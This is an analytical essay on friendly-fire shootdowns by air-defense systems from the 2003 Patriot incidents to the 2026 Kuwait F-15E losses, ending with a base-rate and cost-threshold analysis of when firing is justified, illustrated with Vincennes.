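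The pilot's error is better documented. The Defense Science Board recorded that an American pilot fired on a battery he believed was an enemy missile system, and the Air Force insisted that he had not known whose radar it was. Like the crew in Kuwait, he detected a signal that was consistent with an attack and concluded that he was under attack.

### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division on its way to Baghdad. Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, flew one of them. Navy officials told his father that White had radioed that he saw two missiles launch. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

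Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary of its investigation. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators in three places made the same mistake. A Patriot battery took White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, the Information and Coordination Central, which marked the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected the aircraft and concluded that it was a missile heading for them and the troops they were defending. With each report the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

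Accounts differ on what order the command post then gave. The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary quoted by NBC News, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles were launched, and the proper procedures for obtaining that status were not followed. Central Command did not say which procedures.

Riggs (2004) offers a possible explanation in *Blue On Blue*. He had left the battalion before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources, who told him that an officer in the command post ordered Echo Battery to bring its launchers up to "operate". This started a sequence that ended in an automatic launch. If they were right, the last human decision was to make the launchers ready, and nobody in the battery separately decided to fire. Trench Art reports that US commanders afterwards barred Patriot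 crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic. The ban is consistent with Riggs's account, although commanders might have imposed it anyway after losing two aircraft.

According to the same sources, the screens of Echo's crew showed a ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. It was more convincing than any false track they had seen. The crew could have opened a display showing whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. Neither Riggs's sources nor the press reports of Central Command's summary mention whether anyone queried White's aircraft by IFF, or what reply it gave.

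About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screens suddenly showed the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile instead of an unknown aircraft. According to Riggs, Alpha also had orders to launch. Its officers were farther from the apparent danger and had more time, so they examined the flight data first and held their fire. The pilot returned to his ship. This part of the account relies on anonymous sources, but if it is accurate, checking the aircraft's speed was enough to show that it was not a missile.

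### How several radars could produce one false missile

An F/A-18 flies much more slowly than a ballistic missile, and Central Command did not explain how operators had confused the two. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Postol suggested that Patriot batteries had interfered with each other. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it picks up a neighboring radar's signal, the timing is meaningless, and the computer may place an object where there is nothing. A series of these false positions can look like the path of a very fast object. The system could then match the false track to a real aircraft nearby, and the crew would see a missile instead of a plane.

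John Pike, who directed the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told the magazine that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot radars so close together. Neither man's theory has been officially confirmed. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, declined interviews, and the Army and Central Command would not add to their published statements. But interference would explain why radars in different places made the same unlikely mistake about the same aircraft within seconds.

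The value of the second report depended on whether the radars' errors were independent. Suppose that each radar wrongly shows a missile for one friendly aircraft in a thousand. If the radars go wrong independently, both will make the mistake about the same aircraft only once in a million, and a report from the second strongly confirms the first. If a single cause misleads both, they will both be wrong about once in a thousand, and the second report adds almost nothing. The operators at Karbala treated the reports as independent. They also knew what the others had concluded, because the command post had already marked the track as a missile when the second battery detected it.

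### Warnings before the shootdown

The battalion had known for weeks that its screens showed missiles that did not exist. Riggs, who was with the battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, saw some of these false tracks. Crews were watching one of them when a Raytheon employee burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer said he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practice recognizing them.

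According to an Army report on the war's lessons, which Fort Bliss accidentally posted online in November 2003, a Patriot battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem before the invasion. Nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The report concluded that sharing the experience across the region could have reduced the problem. White's father complained that nobody had told the pilots either.

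False tracks also made it more likely that a crew would ignore a real missile. After the first Patriot interception of the war, a soldier in the control station told Riggs he had wondered at first whether the target was real. Riggs's sources said that the day after White died, Echo Battery's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and was authorized to fire on its own, but its officers did nothing because they no longer trusted the system. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

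Echo Battery fired on a friendly aircraft while in contact with other units, although it held its fire when it was cut off. Contact with the battalion might have saved the Tornado, but near Karbala such contact helped spread a false report.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth was a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Riggs heard Army commanders praise the first interception, on 20 March, for protecting a camp that held 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

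Official claims about Patriot deserve some caution, because the military and Raytheon claimed success rates of up to 80 percent in 1991. Congress's auditors later credited Patriot with at most four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News. The 2003 claims are better supported because they draw on other sensors. The Board conceded that the Iraqi missiles fired in 2003 were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had, though their short range made them harder to intercept at high altitude.

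One of the briefings that the Board received was called "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", which implies that batteries fired at least fifteen volleys. The nine missiles and two aircraft make only eleven targets. The extra volleys may have been second shots at the same missiles, but the Board did not account for them in its published summary.

One of the three shortfalls the Board identified was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". It had also done so in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that there had never been enough resolve to fix it. This record weakens the idea that the Tornado's failure to respond to IFF was an isolated event. After the F/A-18's loss, according to Trench Art, commanders told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable, even though an enemy can imitate it more easily.

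The Board's second criticism was that Patriot, AWACS aircraft and Aegis ships did not share a common picture of the sky. The necessary links often did not exist, though people tended to assume that each system passed its data to the others and that somebody matched the tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Board recommended better links and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors would have helped the Tornado even with a failed transponder. The F/A-18 shootdown suggests that links also need safeguards against passing errors from one unit to the next.

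The third shortfall was the way Patriot worked with its crew. Automatic operation by crews trained to trust the system suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles, and about 4,000 friendly sorties for each missile that Patriot engaged. The Board wanted operators to have more control over the battery's major actions, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. But control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down could already have held fire. Alpha Battery's officers also had control, but they had time as well and knew which number to check.

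### What stayed secret and what nobody settled

The Department of Defense kept the Defense Science Board's complete report classified and released only a short summary. The British also released a summary, which the Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* page describes as a non-technical account of a full inquiry. Central Command issued a news release about the Tornado and a summary about the F/A-18. The Board also received information from an Army Inspector General's investigation and an Air Force inquiry into friendly fire, so the government knows more than it has published.

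The Board admitted that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes. According to Riggs, none of the data recorders in Echo Battery's battalion was working, and its soldiers had complained for some time about breakdowns and a shortage of spare parts. If so, investigators could not replay what the crews had seen on their screens.

Besides the cause of the false missile tracks, the interceptors' behavior remains unexplained. Postol told MIT Technology Review that two of the missiles had changed course significantly to reach the friendly jets. He thought they should have been searching only a small area around the target the battery had predicted, so something was also wrong with their homing. Accounts differ on which type of interceptor hit the Tornado. MIT Technology Review names the older PAC-2, which explodes near its target, and FlightGlobal names the newer PAC-3, which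 strikes it directly.

People also disagree about who was responsible. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, told MIT Technology Review that the main weakness was the software and that Raytheon did not understand it well enough. Raytheon's spokesman pointed to combat identification and shared awareness, which the Board had said were problems beyond Patriot. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on software in military accidents, blames the distance between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. It argues that the Army could not have prevented the shootdowns by improving its own culture and organization.

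The classification criteria and the false tracks are good evidence for the article's view of the software. But the Army also sent a battery to war without its communications equipment and did not pass on what the battery in Jordan had learned. Even with the software unrepaired, that warning would have given the crew near Karbala a reason to check the track's speed before making their launchers ready.

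## Shootdowns and missed attacks since 2020

Iranian, Russian, American and Kuwaiti forces have each shot down a civilian or allied aircraft since 2020, using very different equipment. Some of the causes were also present in Iraq in 2003, including identification equipment that had failed without the crew's knowledge and a unit that could not reach its headquarters. The US Navy wrote a 152-page report on one of these cases, but the governments involved in another have published almost nothing. In January 2024, American forces in Jordan made the opposite error when they did not fire at a drone that killed three soldiers.

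### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an air-defense operator in Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air-defense crews were expecting a counterattack. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, then said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

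Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board explained the mistake in its final report in March 2021. The operator's Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle, had recently moved, and its crew had not realigned the radar with north. Every direction on its display was therefore wrong by 107 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the capital from the southwest. The operator tried to report the aircraft to his coordination center, but the message did not get through. He had orders to wait for permission but fired without it, then fired again about half a minute later.

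The misalignment can't fully explain the mistake. Rotating a radar picture changes an object's apparent bearing and heading, but not its height, distance or speed. The operator could still have seen that the contact was climbing, which an attacking cruise missile would have little reason to do, and flying much more slowly than a typical cruise missile. Several other airliners had left the same airport that morning. As on Vincennes, the radar's height data were correct and were evidence against an attack.

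The misidentification also left the operator only ten seconds to decide. He had concluded that the contact was a cruise missile approaching Tehran, which would have required a quick decision, but an airliner leaving the city did not.

Canada and Ukraine, which both lost many citizens, thought the Iranian report left too much out. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada considered the sequence of events plausible but said Iran had offered little evidence for it and had not explained the failings behind it. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, dismissed the report as an attempt to hide the true causes.

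Some of the victims' families believe that Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 deliberately. In May 2021 an Ontario judge agreed that the attack was intentional, but Iran did not defend the case, so the families' evidence went unchallenged. A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government, which could use intelligence as well as public information, reported a month later that it had found no evidence of premeditation. It thought that the operator had probably decided to fire on his own, and it held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open while their air defenses were on high alert. Misidentification is therefore the most likely explanation, but the details of how it happened come from the Iranian government.

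### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

Closing the airspace might also have saved Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243. On 25 December 2024 it was trying to land in fog at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defenses were responding to Ukrainian drones. Something damaged its controls. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

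Russia's aviation agency at first suggested that the aircraft had hit birds. Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologized to President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan because the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but he did not say Russia had caused it. Aliyev said Russian fire had hit the aircraft by accident, and complained that Russia had closed the airspace only afterwards. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, in February 2025, described holes made in the aircraft by metal objects but did not identify their source.

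In October 2025 Putin told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten meters from the airliner. He blamed Ukrainian drones in the area and technical faults in the Russian system. His account makes it fairly clear that Russian weapons did the damage, but it does not show that anyone misidentified the airliner. The crew or their software may have mistaken its track for a drone's. Or the crew may have fired at a real drone, and the missiles may have homed in on the larger aircraft or exploded near it by chance. Better identification would have prevented a mistake about the track, but if the missiles strayed from a real drone, only keeping the airliner out of the area would have protected it.

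Putin stressed that the missiles had not struck the airliner directly. That is weak evidence about what the missile crew were aiming at, because many air-defense missiles are designed to explode near their target and hit it with fragments. Grozny's air traffic controllers knew that an airliner was there, but neither Putin nor the Kazakh preliminary report described what the missile crew had seen on their screens or how long they had to decide.

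### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December local time, three days before the crash at Aktau, the crew of USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser of the same class as Vincennes. The crew believed they were firing at anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen.

Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect such missiles. The Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). That evening, aircraft from the carrier Harry S. Truman, which Gettysburg was protecting, had struck targets in Yemen for the first time, and the Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. The strike group (the carrier, its escorts and its aircraft) shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a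 US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. There were reports of more drones in the air.

The F/A-18F had been refueling other jets and was coming in to land on Truman. Its pilot and weapon systems officer saw a missile leave Gettysburg and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before the missile reached the jet, and a rescue team recovered them with at most minor injuries.

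About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at another F/A-18, which had recently refueled from the first. Its crew had just watched the first jet explode. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot turned on his afterburners and put his hand on the ejection handle, then saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet, which shook. Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

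### How friendly jets became missiles on Gettysburg

IFF and Link 16 should both have shown the crew that the jets were American. Link 16 is a radio network through which ships and aircraft exchange tracks and friendly aircraft report their own position and identity.

Link 16 and the IFF equipment had both been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening, after the strikes began. The IFF equipment sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, failed to show encrypted Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies to the tracks that Gettysburg shared with other ships and aircraft. TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. The Washington Times (2025) attributes this to a shift change in the combat information center while the jets were returning.

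A crew can judge how strongly a missing IFF reply suggests a missile only if they know whether their equipment is working. If a working set receives replies from 98 of every 100 friendly jets and never from a missile, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If faults make the set miss half of the friendly jets, silence is only twice as likely from a missile. If the set misses all of them, silence doesn't help the crew tell the two apart. The new watch on Gettysburg saw contacts without valid replies and, in the investigators' words, had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

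Other sources of information were also poor that night. Gettysburg had reduced her radar coverage so that a helicopter could land on her, and restored it only shortly before the launches. An E-2D, a carrier aircraft that normally extends the ships' radar coverage, had radar problems. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets came back, and people on Gettysburg concluded that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, which would have meant that any aircraft still approaching was almost certainly an enemy.

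The crew's consoles labeled the jets "unknown", and the Navy's summary does not explain how the jets came to be identified as cruise missiles. The investigation was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The jets may have been mistaken for missiles partly because a jet landing on a carrier descends towards the ships that a missile would be attacking. They may also have seemed to appear suddenly because radar coverage had only just returned. Both explanations are guesses, but the Tornado in 2003 had also looked like a missile because it was coming down to land.

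The case falls between Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns. Gettysburg's equipment left out the information that would have cleared the jets, and the crew took them for the threat it had been fighting all evening. The equipment did not identify the jets as hostile, whereas Patriot's software had identified the Tornado as hostile.

### Who could have stopped the Gettysburg launches

The investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The people controlling the return to Truman knew the jets were there, but the carrier and the cruiser were giving the aircrews conflicting information.

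At 11:25 p.m. GMT a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the crew had reported a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, waited almost five minutes before ordering anyone to hold or cease fire. Because Gettysburg launched both missiles within about a minute, a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet. But the crew had also targeted a third jet, and for most of those five minutes only the crew's own decision not to fire protected it. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

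The Navy judged Gettysburg's captain much more harshly than Fogarty had judged Captain Rogers. The Gettysburg investigation called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", and added that people at several levels could have prevented it. It found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The evidence each captain had makes the difference in verdicts hard to explain. Both had recently come under attack, and both had correct information aboard or nearby that did not reach them. However, Rogers could cite a report that the aircraft was an F-14 and several unanswered warnings. The American reviewers in 1988 could also blame Iran for letting the airliner fly, whereas everyone involved in the Red Sea incident was in the US Navy.

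Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, left the post in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the report does not make clear whether the Navy dismissed him. Navy officials would not tell reporters who had been punished or how. Much earlier, aircrew had described the shootdown to squadron mates in accounts that later appeared on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed accountable and nothing was being done to prevent another.

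U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) officially summarized the causes as too little training together and a lack of both cohesion in the strike group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser. "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for insisting that a colleague or superior correct a mistake. Commander Carlson of Sides regretted not doing this in 1988.

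The criticism of training is well supported. Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group, and rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. A strike group staff official told investigators that the group exercise had lasted two days, which left no time to find out what did not work and try something else. Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defense but took no part in planning that night's mission. The group's air defense plan went out without full approval and did not reach every unit. When commanders reassigned strike jets to hunt drones, Hodges was surprised and called his superiors to object.

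The summary did not mention the faulty equipment, although Navy officials discussed it freely with reporters. One said the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on the cruiser, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis since the shootdown. Navy ships had been fighting in the region with software faults for months. More than 30 ships had taken part, and Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet, which suggests that the faults alone did not cause the shootdown. But a better-trained crew could have compensated for the broken IFF only if someone had told them it was broken. Reports of these failures had not gone properly up the chain of command, and the strike group had left the faults largely unaddressed.

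Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame for this. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of the poor equipment and the strike group's inexperience. He thought that if he had, his staff would have asked more questions and given the ships better support.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on the third day of the US and Israeli war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said in its first statement, carried in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says*, that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged this. Hindustan Times' *Kuwait shoots down US jets* notes that an Iranian drone had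 killed six American soldiers at the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba the day before, so Kuwaiti crews had just seen the consequences of a missed attack.

Within two days, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the three F-15s, although many people had assumed that a ground battery was responsible. The newspaper cited sources who knew the investigation's first findings, but Reuters could not independently confirm the story, according to *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, from the Greek outlet Zougla. Iran's armed forces claimed to have hit an American aircraft that came down in Kuwait, but Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ruled out enemy fire.

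New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) suggested that a Patriot battery was responsible instead and called this the general consensus, but did not say what the consensus was based on. It acknowledged a problem with this theory, since Patriot batteries in the Gulf mainly defend against ballistic missiles, which look quite different from an F-15 on radar. But Patriot crews near Karbala mistook an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile in 2003, which weakens the objection.

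The survival of all six crew members is better evidence for a fighter. Patriot missiles killed everyone on board the two aircraft they hit in 2003. A former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the jets had probably come under fire from behind by heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads. The official wording does not contradict the newspaper's story, since a fighter on patrol is also part of a country's air defenses. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the warning about AI does not fit the case well, because a person chose to attack.

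An error by a fighter pilot would also be harder to excuse than one by a ground crew, because a pilot, unlike a radar operator, can fly closer and look at the aircraft. Central Command gave the time of the incident as 11:03 p.m. Eastern time, which was 7:03 a.m. in Kuwait, after sunrise. The former pilot said that a pilot on such a mission should query the contact's transponder and, without a friendly reply, identify it by eye. He thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that a jet merely flying past showed no hostile intent.

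Some Iranian fighters also have two engines and two tail fins, so a pilot who expected Iranian aircraft and saw a formation from behind could have made the mistake more easily than the former pilot suggests. A single mistake would also explain all three losses, because a pilot who had decided that one of the jets was Iranian would naturally assume the other two were as well and see no reason to check them separately.

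Nobody outside the investigations knows whether the F-15Es were sending IFF codes, whether the Kuwaiti equipment could read them, or how long the pilot who fired had to decide. Central Command and Kuwait both opened inquiries, but neither appears to have published its findings. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in late September that the Congressional Research Service was listing the three jets as lost to friendly fire. The friendly-fire finding is firm, but the identification of the shooter depends on anonymous officials, and the cause of the mistake is unknown.

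### The drone at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the Syrian border, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. American officials blamed Iran-backed militias, which had attacked American forces in the region more than 150 times since October 2023. According to two unnamed officials cited the next day in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), the drone flew in low while an American drone was returning to the base, and the defenders may have confused the two, so nobody tried to shoot it down.

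If this is right, the soldiers in Jordan let an attacker through because they were expecting an American drone. This was the opposite of the mistake made by Gettysburg's crew, who thought all their own aircraft were back and treated the late ones as missiles. A rule to hold fire whenever friendly aircraft are due back would have saved the F/A-18, but at Tower 22 it would have made no difference or done harm. The people flying the American drone knew where it was, so comparing its position with the radar track could have exposed the mistake.

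In February, however, The Washington Post reported an initial military assessment that the defenders had probably never detected the drone, perhaps because it flew too low. If so, nobody misidentified it, and the remedy would be sensors that can detect low-flying drones rather than better identification. The base also relied on electronic jamming and had no weapon suited to destroying a drone in flight, so even identifying the drone correctly might not have stopped it. Both explanations were preliminary. The Post's is more credible because it came from an assessment, whereas the officials on the first day were passing on early accounts, so Tower 22 is poor evidence that soldiers have mistaken an enemy for a friend.

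### Which causes recur

In each of the four shootdowns, someone on the shooter's side could have identified the aircraft. Airport controllers in Tehran and Grozny knew which airliners they were handling, Truman's controllers were bringing the F/A-18s in to land, and American commanders had sent out the F-15Es. The people who fired either could not reach these controllers and commanders, did not ask them, or did not get a clear answer. The Kuwaiti case is the least certain because the link between the Kuwaiti pilot and the Americans may have been working.

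Defenders also often fired while expecting or facing retaliation. The Iranian operator and Gettysburg's crew fired within hours of an attack by their own side, while waiting for the enemy to respond, and the Kuwaitis were already under Iranian fire. A force's own aircraft are likely to be returning from a mission at such times. Expecting an attack was reasonable in each case, but it could not show which contact was the enemy.

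Faulty equipment contributed to the loss of Flight 752 and the F/A-18, and in both cases the operators did not know about the fault. The Tornado's crew also did not know about their equipment fault in 2003. In the most distinctive failure of that year, software labeled a friendly aircraft as hostile and the operators accepted the label. On present evidence, no later case has repeated this failure, though the faults Putin mentioned at Grozny could turn out to include one like it.

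| Case | Wrong belief | Equipment | Communication | Expected threat | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, 2020 | Airliner was a cruise missile | Radar misaligned by 107 degrees | Operator's report did not get through | American counterattack | Missiles certain; details depend on Iran's account |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Possibly that the drone was American | Drone may have flown below the sensors' view | Unknown | Militia attacks, but also a returning American drone | Weak; early explanations conflict |
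| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Landing jets were cruise missiles | IFF and Link 16 faults, reduced radar coverage | Watch unaware of faults; cease-fire calls ignored or unheard | Houthi missiles and drones | Strong, though the Navy redacted much of the report |
| Flight 8243, 2024 | Not established | Faults that Russia has not specified | Airspace closed too late, according to Azerbaijan | Ukrainian drones | Russian missiles acknowledged; misidentification unproven |
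| F-15Es, 2026 | Presumably that the jets were Iranian | Unknown | Unknown | Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones | Friendly fire acknowledged; shooter reported anonymously; cause unknown |

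## Base rates and error costs: how likely and how costly a wrong shot was

A crew that expects an attack still has to judge how many of the aircraft on its screens are attackers. In Iraq in 2003, almost none were. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The base rate, meaning the share of hostile objects among everything a unit observes, was therefore about one in 4,500.

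### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The coalition had about 60 Patriot units, and many of them watched the same flights. If each unit had seen every sortie once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. No unit saw every sortie, but an aircraft could pass the same unit on its way out and on its way back. The Board put the number of possible observations "in the millions".

Suppose there were two million observations during the war, and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million. On average it would have made two such mistakes, and the chance of at least one would have been about 86%.

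The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, and its match with the two aircraft that Patriot shot down does not prove it correct. If Riggs's sources were right that one battery's screens showed fifteen false missiles at once, the software made mistakes far more often, and crews who disbelieved it prevented most of the shots. The 86% chance of at least one mistake also assumes that mistakes happen independently. If each fault misled four batteries together, as interference between radars might, there would still be two mistakes on average, but the chance of at least one would fall to 39%.

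Patriot is known to have engaged only eleven targets, and two of them were friendly. Those two wrong shots came in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. When there are very few enemies, even a small error rate among friendly aircraft makes a large share of the shots wrong.

People often neglect base rates. Bar-Hillel (1977), in a study sponsored by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, called this the base-rate fallacy and presented it as a problem for military decisions. Training can encourage it by making missiles as common as friendly aircraft. Suppose an exercise has 1,000 of each, and the software labels every missile correctly but mislabels 1% of the aircraft as missiles. A "missile" label is then right 99% of the time. In Iraq, with 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, the same software would produce 410 false labels and nine true ones, so the label would be right about 2% of the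 time. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general rule for converting a probability from one base rate to another. The rule holds only if missiles and friendly aircraft each look the same in both settings.

Patriot's software labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the base rate for that label was even lower. All nine Iraqi missiles were ballistic, and if Postol was right that Iraq had no anti-radiation missiles, every Patriot report of an Iraqi one had to be false.

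### Two counts from the Gulf

The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry gave two counts that suggest very different odds that a suspicious aircraft over the Gulf in 1988 was civilian. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman Center, which controlled air traffic in the region, in the week ending 13 July, a rate of nearly 8,000 a month. But of the 150 radio challenges American forces issued between 2 June and 2 July, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A captain who relied on that log might have concluded that an aircraft worth challenging was about 60 times as likely to be Iranian military as civilian.

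The log contains so few airliners because crews challenged only aircraft that already worried them. The inquiry found that airliners were fairly easy to recognize if they flew high and stayed away from Iran, so crews had no reason to challenge them. If ships had challenged every aircraft, airliners would have made up most of the log. The airline count is too broad because it includes many flights that no captain would have suspected.

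Rogers needed to know instead what share of the aircraft that left Bandar Abbas and flew out over the Gulf were attackers. Of the ten civil flights due to leave the airport on 3 July, nine were going to other Iranian cities. Only Flight 655, which flew twice a week, was to cross the Gulf. The inquiry listed eight F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas between 25 June and 2 July. An aircraft on this path could therefore easily have been a fighter, and the crew's suspicion of an F-14 was more reasonable than the airline count implies.

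An F-14 was still unlikely to attack. The last Iranian air attack on shipping that the inquiry could confirm was on 2 February, when two F-4s fired Maverick missiles at a tanker. Iran had rarely used fighters against ships after August 1986, apparently to conserve them. The strongest evidence for expecting an attack was the battle of 18 April, when Iranian F-4s took off during a fight at sea and one kept closing on the cruiser USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings. That battle resembled Rogers's situation more closely than an ordinary patrol did, because he was also in a fight at sea, but it was only one case.

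### When to fire

A captain who knew the probability of an attack would still need to know how high it had to be before he fired. Call that probability p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Then:

Expected cost of firing = (1 − p) × F, and expected cost of holding fire = p × M.

If p is the probability that an aircraft is hostile, M is the harm from not firing at a hostile aircraft, and F is the harm from shooting down a civilian or friendly one, then firing is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M).

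If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a captain should fire when the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. That can mean firing at an aircraft that is almost ten times as likely to be harmless as hostile. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that is right to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to computer-security alerts, and adds that analysts should also look at uncertain alerts slightly below the threshold. That is sensible when a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. A missile can't be recalled, so the equivalent for a ship is asking another ship to look again.

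F and M have to measure how much the decision changes the loss. Elkan found this done wrongly in a widely used set of loan data, which assigned a cost to turning away a good customer but not to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. On a ship, M is smaller than the full loss from a hit, because the attacker might miss anyway and the ship's missile might fail to stop the attacker.

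The cost M also depends on what "hostile" means. If it means that the aircraft intends to attack, M has to allow for attacks that fail. If it means that the aircraft will hit the ship, the probability p already allows for them, and M should not count them again. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn doctors against this kind of double counting in *The threshold model revisited*.

### A worked example for Vincennes

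The following numbers are invented. They show how the reports that Rogers received could have combined, not how likely an attack really was.

Suppose that, before any reports, there was one attacker for every 200 harmless aircraft on this path in such circumstances. These are the prior odds. Each report then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the number of times more often the report occurs with an attacker than with a harmless aircraft. Let the ratio be 20 for the Mode 2 reply, 3 for the unanswered warnings and 10 for the reported descent:

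1/200 × 20 × 3 × 10 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 that the aircraft was hostile are a probability of 75%. Those odds relied on reports that the airliner had sent a Mode 2 reply and was descending, and both reports were wrong. Without them, the odds are 3 to 200, a probability of about 1.5%. Firing then makes sense only if M, the harm from not firing at a hostile aircraft, is more than about 67 times F, the harm from shooting down one that isn't hostile.

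Admiral Crowe considered the crew's errors one at a time and argued that none was critical. At M = 10F, the example supports him on each error alone. The probability is 13% without the Mode 2 reply and 23% without the descent, both above the 9% threshold. With neither, it falls far below the threshold. Carlucci's stronger claim, that even together the errors made no decisive difference, is false on these numbers.

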